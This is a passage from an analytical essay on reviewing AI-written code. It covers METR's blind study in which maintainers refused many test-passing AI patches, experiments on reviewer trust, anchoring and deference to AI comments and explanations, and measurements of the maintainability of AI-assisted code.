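Strictness matters in practice because a reviewer usually has to decide whether a single design is good enough. If the scores follow a bell curve, two of the ICAE-Bench annotators would agree on which of two programs had the better design about 62% of the time. They would agree on whether a single program passed a mark in the middle of the scores about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

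## Maintainers who reviewed AI patches without knowing the author

In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers decided whether to merge small changes written by AI models and by people, without knowing which were which. They refused more than half of the AI changes that had passed automated tests. They also refused about a third of the human changes, although their projects had already merged all of them.

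### Four maintainers of three projects

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from twelve popular Python projects, each paired with the fix the project merged (Brand and Denain, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025). Its automatic grader applies an AI's patch (a set of changes to a program's files) and runs tests to check that the problem is gone and nothing else has broken.

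METR took patches that five models had written for this benchmark: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the grader.

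The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood before the fix. They worked in batches that never contained two patches for the same problem. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They also estimated how far along the patch was towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%, and how confident they were. They saw many problems several times, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

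METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They did not have the automated checks that usually run tests and inspect formatting, because these would not work on such old versions of the projects. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI because the models had not been set up to write proper ones.

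The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. METR does not claim that this blinding was perfect, and the maintainers may sometimes have guessed whether a patch came from a person or an AI. The human fixes are part of each project's history, AI code has recognisable patterns, and anyone who sees several fixes for the same old bug can infer that people did not write most of them.

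### The gap between the tests and the maintainers

Some maintainers are strict with everybody's code, so METR compared their decisions on AI patches with their decisions on human ones. They accepted 68% of the human patches. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score would be

$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

The grader passes every human patch, so its own scores need no adjustment.

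On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures are enough to recover the rates behind them. With $g$ for the percentage of AI patches that passed the grader and $m$ for the percentage that maintainers would merge,

$$g - m = 34.9 \qquad g - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2$$

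This makes $g$ about 58% and $m$ about 23%, so maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches, which had passed the same tests. METR says maintainers would refuse roughly half of the test-passing AI patches even after the adjustment, but this calculation puts the adjusted figure nearer 42%.

METR warns against treating the study as a comparison between AI and human programmers. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems.

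In calculating the overall gap, METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the grader. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and found that the grader had wrongly rejected a patch for only one problem. With so few problems, the true rate could be almost one in five. The assumption also calls for some caution because OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 audited problems that its o3 model had often failed. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. These flaws do not affect the comparison of 40% with 68%, which covers only patches that passed.

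OpenAI also found that newer models could reproduce some of the human fixes from memory. If METR's five models could do the same, some of their patches were close copies of code the projects had already merged. That should have made maintainers accept more AI patches.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could be due to the project, the patches or that maintainer's standards. METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores from older to newer models. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

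### Why maintainers refused patches

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed to solve the problem or contained a bug, it broke other code in the project, or it worked but was badly written, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

All these patches had passed the tests, but METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional failures, as quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul points out in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that damage to other code was rare.

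Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its patches that passed. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement was mostly in quality, an area where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

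METR's code quality category includes objections to both design and style, without separating them. The number of patches that maintainers refused for code quality is therefore an upper limit on the number they refused mainly for design.

A working patch can fail on design alone, as an example from another project shows. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by the AI company Cognition that turns maintainers' standards into grading criteria. One task asks for a single function, LOG_WARNING, through which a program should print all its warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8's code consistently sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and the rest straight to the error output, where LOG_WARNING also sends its text. The user sees the same warning as with the maintainer's preferred version. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING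 to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer's criteria treat this as a reason to refuse the patch, and another programmer can check that reason, as with Doernenburg's empty string.

### The human patches as a test of the judges

Maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had once merged. They accepted 32 (68%) and refused 15, which shows how far such decisions could be repeated.

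This is the study's only real evidence about consistency, because METR randomly divided the scikit-learn patches between the two maintainers instead of having both review the same ones. The evidence is also one-sided. METR resubmitted only human patches that the projects had already accepted, so a maintainer who accepted everything would have scored 100%.

On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they gave around 85% of them a rating of at least 80%. They accepted only 68%, so they must have rejected at least 17% of all the human patches despite rating them 80% or higher, which is more than half of the rejections. Much of their disagreement with the original reviewers was therefore about how good a patch must be to merge, which resembles the differences in strictness among the annotators who scored generated programs.

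AI patches still did worse than human ones when METR repeated the analysis with a more lenient rule, under which a patch passed if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there. The unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, which implies that about 59% of the test-passing AI patches met the lenient standard. About 85% of the human patches also met it. The difference between AI and human patches was 26 points under the lenient rule and 28 under the strict one, so strictness does not explain why AI patches did worse.

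A sample of 47 also gives only a rough estimate of the human acceptance rate. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{47}} \approx 0.13$$

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its confidence intervals. In its example of a model with 34% of its patches accepted, the adjusted score could range from 42% to 62%. This source of error alone could put the average gap of 24 points between about 16 and 30 points. The formula treats the 47 decisions as independent, but they came from four people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger, though it would have to be much larger to eliminate the gap.

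The adjustment also assumes that maintainers make only one kind of mistake, which is to refuse good patches. If they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, and accept 34% of a model's patches overall, then the share of its patches that are good is

$$\frac{34 - 10}{68 - 10} \approx 41\%$$

METR's method would give 50%. Nobody knows how often these maintainers accepted a bad patch, because finding out would require an independent way to identify bad patches.

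### Why they refused a third of the human patches

Changed standards may explain some of the refusals. Brand and Denain found that half of the benchmark's problems date from 2020 or earlier, and some are up to 12 years old. A maintainer who refuses an old patch because the project has since adopted better conventions is not inconsistent. METR could test this explanation by comparing how often maintainers accepted older and newer human patches.

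The lack of automated checks may have made maintainers more cautious. Reviewers can normally check test results if they suspect a change breaks something, and a program reports formatting mistakes. These maintainers knew only that the patch had passed some tests, so they may have requested changes over doubts that a full set of checks would have settled.

The maintainers also could not discuss a patch with its author. Normally, a request for changes often starts a conversation that ends in a merge, and OpenAI notes that open-source code often results from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. METR counted every request for changes as a refusal, however small the change. This helps explain how maintainers could refuse patches they thought were nearly ready. But it does not explain why the new reviewers wanted changes to the human patches, which were the final versions that the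 original reviewers had approved.

Personal taste probably accounts for part of that. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021), a study of two open-source communities, describes a patch that one reviewer approved and another blocked for covering too little. They discussed its scope for five days without agreeing, and a month later the author abandoned it. Reviewers can even disagree about whether a patch works. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), five professional developers labelled each patch correct, incorrect or unknown, and all five chose the same label for only 62.4% of the patches.

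Ritter told LeadDev that the refusals on quality grounds in METR's study, too, most likely reflected the maintainers' opinions. That may be true of many individual refusals, but the same maintainers applied their opinions to human patches and accepted far more of them. Opinion could explain the difference only if the maintainers shared a dislike of something typical of AI code, such as wordiness. That dislike might be fair, since wordy code takes longer to read. The human patches also had an advantage, because developers had already improved many of them in response to reviewers' comments.

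The data cannot show how much each explanation contributed. They suggest that a single maintainer's refusal is weak evidence that a patch is bad, but that the lower acceptance rate across hundreds of AI patches is fairly strong evidence that the AI patches had more faults, or more serious ones, than the human patches.

### Patches of seventeen lines

The human patches in METR's sample changed an average of about 17 lines, which leaves little room for design. According to Brand and Denain, 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes and only 4% involve restructuring code. The benchmark's annotators estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the project could fix about nine in ten problems within an hour.

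A maintainer can still object that a short patch ignores an existing function or puts a check in the wrong place, but hardly any of these patches would involve deciding how to divide up a program. In the online shop, the equivalent task would be correcting a rounding error in the invoice rather than deciding whether the shop needs a separate pricing part. We can therefore infer little from the maintainers' decisions about how reliably they would judge an architecture.

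METR had previously looked at larger changes. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), its staff gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial that had measured developers' speed. The human versions of these changes averaged more than 500 lines and had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's work passed all the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. Those four had the following problems:

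| Problem | Patches affected, out of four |
|---|---|
| Too few tests | 4 |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 3 |
| Formatting and similar faults | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is verbose or hard to maintain | 2 |
| Incorrect core function | 1 |

Different rules may explain much of the gap between "none out of 15" and the later study's far better result. The staff rejected patches with too few tests, a problem METR later told the maintainers to ignore. Only two of the four patches that passed the tests had the kind of problem that could include poor design.

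One of these two added a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. It passed all 26 tests. The reviewer objected that it was wordier than the human version, repeated unnecessary checks, and did not use the project's existing function for counting such characters. METR estimated that the whole patch, which also lacked tests and documentation, would take 15 minutes to fix.

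The objection about the existing function is reasonable, but another reviewer might have defended the AI's code because it finds all the boundaries in one pass and stores them. The human version goes through the text twice, first to count the characters and then to cut out the piece. Whether saving a pass is worth a few extra lines depends on how long the texts are and how much the maintainers value reuse.

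The staff were not maintainers of either project, they knew that an AI had written the patches, and they compared each one with the human version. They also had no human patches to review by the same rules, so nobody can tell how many ordinary human contributions would have passed. The later study suggests well below 100%. METR improved on all of these points in 2026, but with much smaller patches. Neither study shows how consistently maintainers judge a large change when they do not know its source.

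### Newer models

Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the newest model in the maintainer study, and current models do much better on the benchmark. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, cautioned that even large gaps close quickly at the current pace of progress.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested 18 more recent models, which solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the problems they attempted in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers removed each block of changed code from the successful patches in turn and reran the tests to see whether it was needed. On average, 88.7% of the blocks in an AI patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in a developer's patch, so by this measure the AI patches contained slightly less unnecessary code.

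That advantage depends on the method. The benchmark's tests miss some useful behaviour, so Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch did. On this stricter comparison, the AI patches were 4.5 points behind. Necessary code can also be badly designed. For example, the extra lines that Claude Opus 4.8 sent straight to the error output were all needed to print the warning.

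The FrontierCode benchmark comes closer to testing a maintainer's decision. A patch scored zero if it failed any criterion the maintainer considered essential. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. To keep personal taste from deciding the result, each task's writer also had to write a different but valid solution. If that solution failed, the criteria counted as too rigid, though the same person decided which alternatives were valid.

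## Reviewers who defer to AI

The maintainers in METR's study did not know which patches an AI had written. In ordinary work, reviewers usually know, and they often also see the AI's own description of the change or a second AI's comments on it. Any of these might lead them to approve a design without assessing it. Several experiments have tested some of these influences, but only on short pieces of code, not whole designs.

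### Trust, anchoring and overload

Suppose an agent has divided up the online shop, and a developer approves the result without working out whether the division makes sense. The developer may trust the agent because its last ten designs caused no trouble. Or the agent's summary may mention the new tax rules, so the developer checks those carefully and never notices that the basket keeps its own copy of every price. This is anchoring, in which a judgement stays close to its starting point. Or the change may be 4,000 lines long, with six more changes waiting for review, so the developer only runs the tests.

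Each of these causes needs a different remedy. Hiding the author's identity would help against misplaced trust, but it wouldn't help a reviewer with 4,000 lines to read. Smaller changes would help that reviewer. To limit anchoring, reviewers can form their own view before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that people relied on AI advice less uncritically when they had to decide first.

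The same paper separates two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the automated aid did not flag. Trust can cause both, but anchoring mainly causes omissions. These are a particular worry in design because the architects who rated microservice diagrams spotted surplus lines more easily than missing services, even without an AI directing their attention.

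### When deferring is reasonable

Junior developers often accept a senior colleague's design without fully understanding it, and they are often right to. Deference to an AI is likewise warranted if the AI is better than the reviewer at that kind of decision and the reviewer has good grounds for thinking so. Without such grounds, deference is unwarranted even if the design turns out well. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of under-reliance, which Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Plausible Is Not Enough* as rejecting useful contributions despite sufficient evidence for them.

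A reviewer can be right to defer to an AI on one part of a design but not on another. Doernenburg's agent correctly matched GitHub's "repositories" to GitLab's "projects", and a developer new to GitLab could reasonably have left that to the agent. But the agent also rewrote functions that CCMenu already had, and Doernenburg's judgment was better than the agent's on that part.

Good grounds for deferring to an AI agent are hard to find. A team's record of accepting 200 of the agent's designs is weak evidence that the designs were good, because reviewers who were deferring would have accepted most of them regardless. The team needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own approvals, such as how much work later changes took.

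### What an AI label does to a reviewer's attention

If developers trust AI too much, they might look less closely at code that carries an AI label. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) by tracking the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, who averaged seven years in the industry. Each practitioner reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, and had up to ten minutes per file.

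People had written all the code, which came from two popular open-source projects as they stood before October 2021. The researchers told participants to imagine a company that let developers use a chatbot called CodeForgeAI, provided they labelled its code. The researchers then attached that label to selected passages, some two lines long and others more than twenty. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

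Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added roughly 5 seconds for a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, for a more complicated 25-line passage. It made little difference to how long they looked at the simplest passages.

Khojah and colleagues also measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points, because short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no meaningful effect on this distance, so they conclude that reviewers took longer over labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. That conclusion depends heavily on the measure, because somebody who reads a passage twice, or stops to think about a condition, makes jumps of the usual length but has arguably been more thorough.

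Counting the defects that participants found would have been a better test. The researchers planted faults in every file, such as a wrong variable or function call, along with code smells such as duplication. But they did not score how many of these participants noticed, and they told participants that they would not. The experiment therefore shows where reviewers looked and for how long, but not whether the label made them better or worse at finding faults.

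In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to check labelled code for readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager, who trusted AI code more than human code, claimed to pay it little attention unless there was time to spare, but the eye tracker showed that the manager spent longer on the labelled passages.

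A game developer said that strangely complex code probably had a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but that the same complexity immediately looked suspicious in AI code. Some participants also admitted to reviewing code from senior or familiar colleagues less thoroughly. Reviewers evidently defer to human authors too, and an AI label may remove some of that goodwill.

The experiment is fairly good evidence against the claim that an AI label makes reviewers look less, but weaker evidence that the label makes them more careful. The label came with coloured highlighting and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between prompt and code to see whether they matched, which takes time whoever wrote the code. A fairer comparison would have given the other passages a highlighted note with a colleague's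 name and the same request. Participants also knew that an eye tracker was recording them, and each saw only two labelled files, whereas a developer who sees the label on most of the day's work may soon stop noticing it.

Earlier experiments had roughly similar results. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Huang, Leach and colleagues (not the group that watched 13 developers at work), in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labelled as written by a machine. In another, by Tang and colleagues, 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking when they knew that an AI had written the code. In the largest experiment, reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants were asked to accept or reject a proposed revision. Whether it was labelled "human" or "AI" had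 no statistically supported effect on how often they were right.

But greater suspicion does not necessarily help reviewers judge design. Khojah and colleagues cite an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a patch was automated. Tests can reveal bugs, but both versions of the online shop pass them, so the test results don't show which is better designed.

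Reviewers say they are much stricter with AI. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human and AI pull requests. About 65% said they initially trusted AI pull requests less, and 61% said they required more evidence. The share who would withhold approval if some uncertainty remained was 19% for human work and 44% for AI work. These are self-reports, and asking the same person about both kinds of author encourages them to report a difference.

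All these studies also concern code that somebody else submitted. Many developers approve designs they have spent an hour working on with their own assistant, and they may be less suspicious of those. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, also recounted by Rahman and colleagues, people who programmed with AI help wrote less secure code than people without it but were more confident that it was secure.

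### Reviewers who started from an AI's review

An AI can also influence a reviewer by pointing at things. For Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 29 participants with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed short Java and Python programs. All but one were working as professional developers. The researchers had planted 48 quality issues in the programs, including duplicated code, overly long functions and errors in logic. They compared 72 reviews, 24 of each kind:

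- In a manual review, the developer started from nothing.
- In an AI-assisted review, the developer started from comments by ChatGPT Plus, which then ran on GPT-4.
- In an "ideal" review, the developer started from comments that identified every planted issue. The researchers had written these themselves but presented them as an AI's.

| | Manual | AI-assisted | "Ideal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
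| Median share of planted issues found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's comments reported more issues, but not more of the planted ones. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance. GPT-4's additional issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated how serious the issues were from 1 to 3, and gave these an average of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. In one program, GPT-4 missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16.

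GPT-4's comments already covered 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had searched as well as they did alone and then added what GPT-4 had found, and if the two had missed issues independently, they would have found about

$$1 - (1 - 0.50)(1 - 0.42) = 71\%$$

The developers found 50% of the planted issues. Tufano and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, since the developers found almost none beyond those on GPT-4's list. But GPT-4 may have found only the easy issues, which developers would have noticed anyway. Its list would then have added nothing, even for developers who searched as hard as they would have without it.

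The places where developers commented suggest that they anchored on GPT-4's comments. They commented on 484 different lines in total in the manual reviews and 371 in the AI-assisted ones, although a typical review of either kind covered a similar amount of code. When they had GPT-4's comments, different developers tended to comment on the same lines.

A second review would be less useful to a team if both reviewers started from the same AI comments, because they would tend to notice and miss the same things. They would also agree more often, as they would if they both favored polished designs.

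The study is small enough to have missed a real benefit, as Tufano and colleagues acknowledge. Their statistical model estimates how GPT-4's comments changed the odds of finding a planted issue, and its 95% confidence interval is

$$e^{-0.004 \,\pm\, 1.96 \times 0.351} \approx 0.50 \text{ to } 1.98$$

If developers would find an issue half the time on their own, this is compatible with their finding it anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of the time.

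GPT-4 is also long out of date. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. It caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after merging the change. A reviewer who just copied its list might now catch more bugs than one who ignored it, so anchoring may do less harm than it did in 2024, and some deference about bugs looks warranted.

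There is less reason to extend this to design. Yang and colleagues deliberately left issues such as style and restructuring out of the benchmark, and did not measure false alarms. The AI reviewers were weaker on large, mixed changes and on bugs that could be recognised only by looking at other parts of the program. They did much worse on one company's private code, where more of the bugs required that kind of context. Recognising design flaws often requires it too, so a reviewer who checks only what the AI flags may neglect the places where a person is still most useful.

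Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the AI's review only after they have finished their own. This saves no time, but it lets developers look for problems independently of the AI.

### Explanations that persuade

Developers might judge an AI's advice better if it came with reasons. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, had 34 people accept or reject nine small changes to Python programs with advice from GPT-4o. For three changes, they saw only a recommendation. For another three, they also saw a list of reasons, and for the remaining three, the reasons plus detailed explanations attached to particular lines.

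| | Trust, out of 5 | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| With reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| With reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants trusted the AI most when it gave detailed explanations, but they agreed with it most when it gave only brief reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations gave people more to object to. In their written comments, participants questioned the AI's reasoning only when they had the detailed version. However, the difference in agreement (89% versus 77%) was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a programming error had distributed the tasks unevenly between the conditions.

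More importantly, the AI was never wrong by the study's own standard. Its recommendation always matched what the project had originally decided, so the participants who followed it most were also the most accurate. The study shows that a few plausible reasons make people more likely to go along with an AI, but it cannot show whether they would go along with a bad recommendation. (METR's maintainers refused a third of the human patches that their projects had once merged, so a project's original decision is itself a shaky standard.)

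The participants' speed suggests that they did not study all the explanations. The reasons averaged 320 words and the detailed explanations another 473, while participants spent an average of 166 seconds on each change in that condition. To read everything, they would have needed to read nearly 290 words a minute, faster than most people read ordinary prose, with no time left for the code. The detailed explanations appeared only when a participant pointed at the highlighted code, so many probably went unread. If so, part of the extra trust came from the presence of explanations rather than their content.

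Only 3.4% of the reasons participants wrote for their decisions referred to the AI. Yet agreement rose from 67% to 89% when the AI gave reasons. Participants may have adopted its points about readability as their own, which would make deference hard to detect by asking people why they approved something.

These results may not apply to senior developers. Gao and colleagues recruited participants through the online platform Prolific in May 2025 and paid them $7 an hour. Eight of the 34 participants were students, and only 16 gave a developer's job as their role.

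*Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. An explanation of the hexadecimal bug would meet that condition because a developer can see that the number is wrong, but an explanation of why the shop needs five parts instead of four would not, because the developer would have to work through the alternative to check it.

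### More than a reviewer can read

Reviewers who distrust an AI may still approve its work because it is too complex for them to check. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, whether the revisions were labelled as a person's or an AI's. Complexity seems to have affected their judgement more than the supposed author did.

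Coding agents also increase the number of changes to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its engineers to merge twice as many pull requests. By April 2026 they were merging 2.09 times as many as before, according to MentorCruise's *What Changes in Code Review When AI Writes the First Draft*, but the load on each reviewer had also roughly doubled. A reviewer who used to spend 20 minutes on each pull request now has about 10, unless they spend more time reviewing overall.

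Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports that 48% said they *always* check such code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). The other 52% may check it usually, sometimes or never. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reports the survey less exactly, under a headline that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code. In the same survey, 38% said that AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's, and 61% agreed that it often looks correct but isn't reliable.

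A November 2026 press release from the testing company TestMu AI, *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand*, also reported that 93% of developers had done so. The release does not give the sample size. Its figures cover AI-written tests as well as code, and they include teams and developers who did this only once. There is no comparable figure for human-written code, and most developers have probably merged a colleague's work without fully understanding it.

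Both companies benefit if customers worry about unchecked code, and both surveys rely on what developers say about themselves. The surveys cannot show how often reviewers defer, or whether they defer more with AI. At most, Sonar's answers illustrate that developers can distrust AI and still not fully check its code. If that is common, warning developers not to trust AI will achieve little, because most already don't trust it.

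### An invented example

This example, with invented numbers, shows why deference can harm one team but not another. Suppose that 20 of every 100 designs are flawed, and that reviewers reject half of the flawed designs and, by mistake, a tenth of the sound ones. They accept 10 flawed designs and 72 sound ones, so about 12% of the designs they accept are flawed.

Now suppose an AI produces the designs. They are flawed just as often but so polished that reviewers catch only a quarter of the flawed ones, as the "illusion of correctness" would predict. The flawed share of accepted designs rises to 17%. If the AI improves until only 10 in 100 designs are flawed, that share falls to 8.5%, even though reviewers still catch only a quarter of the flawed ones.

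| Per 100 designs, on average | Flawed | Flawed and refused | Sound but refused | Accepted | Flawed share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human designs | 20 | 10 | 8 | 82 | 12% |
| Polished AI designs | 20 | 5 | 8 | 87 | 17% |
| Polished designs from a better AI | 10 | 2.5 | 9 | 88.5 | 8.5% |

The team with the better AI ends up with the best designs, but review helps it least. With human designs, review lowered the share of flawed designs from 20% to 12%. With the better AI, review lowers that share only from 10% to 8.5%, and reviewers reject nine sound designs to stop two or three flawed ones. If they approved everything unread, 10% of the accepted designs would be flawed, which is still better than the 12% they had with human designs and careful review. On these numbers, reviewers are justified in deferring to the better AI but not to the first one.

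The AI can make up for the weaker review without halving its flaws, since the flawed share returns to its original 12% once about 14 in 100 of its designs are flawed. But the example treats all flaws as equally serious and unrelated to one another. Human designers make different mistakes, whereas an AI might repeat the same one in every system it designs, and reviewers who have stopped looking would let it through each time.

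The team also could not tell from its approvals whether it was using the better AI. Reviewers accept 87 of every 100 designs from the first AI and between 88 and 89 from the better one, although the first produces twice as many flawed designs.

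## What measurements of AI-assisted code show about its design

The most direct way to check whether reviewers were right to approve code is to measure how much work later changes take. This takes a lot of effort because somebody has to make the changes, so most researchers instead use tools that count suspicious patterns in the code.

### A second developer extends the code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) directly measured the later work of extending code. One developer added a feature to RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines, and a different developer then extended the result. Of the 151 people who completed a task, 95% were professional developers.

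In the first phase, participants extended the program's recipe search to include time. They submitted 39 versions written with AI and 37 written without it. Borg and colleagues let participants work the way they preferred, so AI use was not randomly assigned. In the second phase, 75 new developers added cost to the search, all without AI. The researchers randomly assigned the code each developer received, and 40 developers received an AI-assisted version.

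| | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 min | 173 min |
| Average CodeHealth afterwards, out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage afterwards | 70% | 70% |
| Second developers' average rating of their own productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is a score that falls with each code smell detected by a tool from CodeScene, where Borg works. Test coverage is the share of a program's lines that its tests run.

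None of these differences is statistically significant. The AI-assisted code took 37 minutes less to extend, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. The true effect could range from halving the time to adding about a fifth.

Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, so they could reliably detect only large effects. When the first developer was advanced in Java rather than a beginner, the second developer needed an estimated 28% less time, but the interval ran from 58% less to 13% more. Because the experiment did not show a clear difference between beginners' code and advanced developers' code, it is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Some of the "beginners" were experienced in other languages, which may have narrowed the gap between the two groups. Almost half of all participants also took breaks, so many of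 the times are estimates they made later.

In the first phase, AI users finished about 31% faster at the median, and habitual users felt clearly more productive with AI. Becker and colleagues had suggested that AI might save time in small or unfamiliar projects like this one. The developers who inherited AI-assisted code rated their own productivity slightly lower than the others, although their median time was shorter, and both differences could be due to chance.

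The clearest benefit was slightly higher final CodeHealth when a habitual AI user had written the first version with AI. The estimated difference was 0.10 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.19.

RecipeFinder was too small to test an architecture, and some people needed fewer than ten new lines for the second task. The one hint about structure is that, in the first phase, developers without AI moved functions from one class to another an average of 1.89 times each, compared with 0.21 times for AI users. The typical developer in both groups moved none, so a few people account for the difference.

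The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents were common. Most AI users worked with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an agent. They also did not ask the second developers to judge the code before changing it, so the experiment measured how easy the code was to change but not how well reviewers can predict this.

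### More code, and more warnings

He, Kästner and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared how 806 open-source projects changed after adopting Cursor with how similar projects changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If warnings rose in both groups, they attributed only the adopters' extra rise to Cursor.

The warnings came from static analysis, in which a tool inspects code without running it. According to Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, adoption increased warnings by 30% and the complexity of the code by 41%. It also increased the amount of code by 28.6%. Dividing one by the other gives

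$$\frac{1.30}{1.286} \approx 1.01 \qquad \frac{1.41}{1.286} \approx 1.10$$

Warnings per line were therefore only about 1% higher, and complexity per line about 10% higher, than they would have been without Cursor. Most of the deterioration came from having more code. Somebody still has to deal with the additional warnings, but the 30% increase does not mean that the AI's code was 30% worse.

### The structure of 151 Java projects

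Larsen and Moghaddam used the same method to find out whether AI also damaged architecture. They identified 74 Java projects that had adopted agents, based on instruction files written for an agent or changes that named an AI tool as co-author. They compared these with 77 projects of similar popularity, size and activity. They analysed monthly snapshots of each project from six months before adoption to six months after.

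A tool called Arcan counted four "architectural smells", which are patterns in how the parts of a program depend on one another:

- **Cyclic dependency:** parts depend on each other in a circle, so developers can seldom change one alone.
- **Unstable dependency:** a package (a group of related classes) relies on a less stable one.
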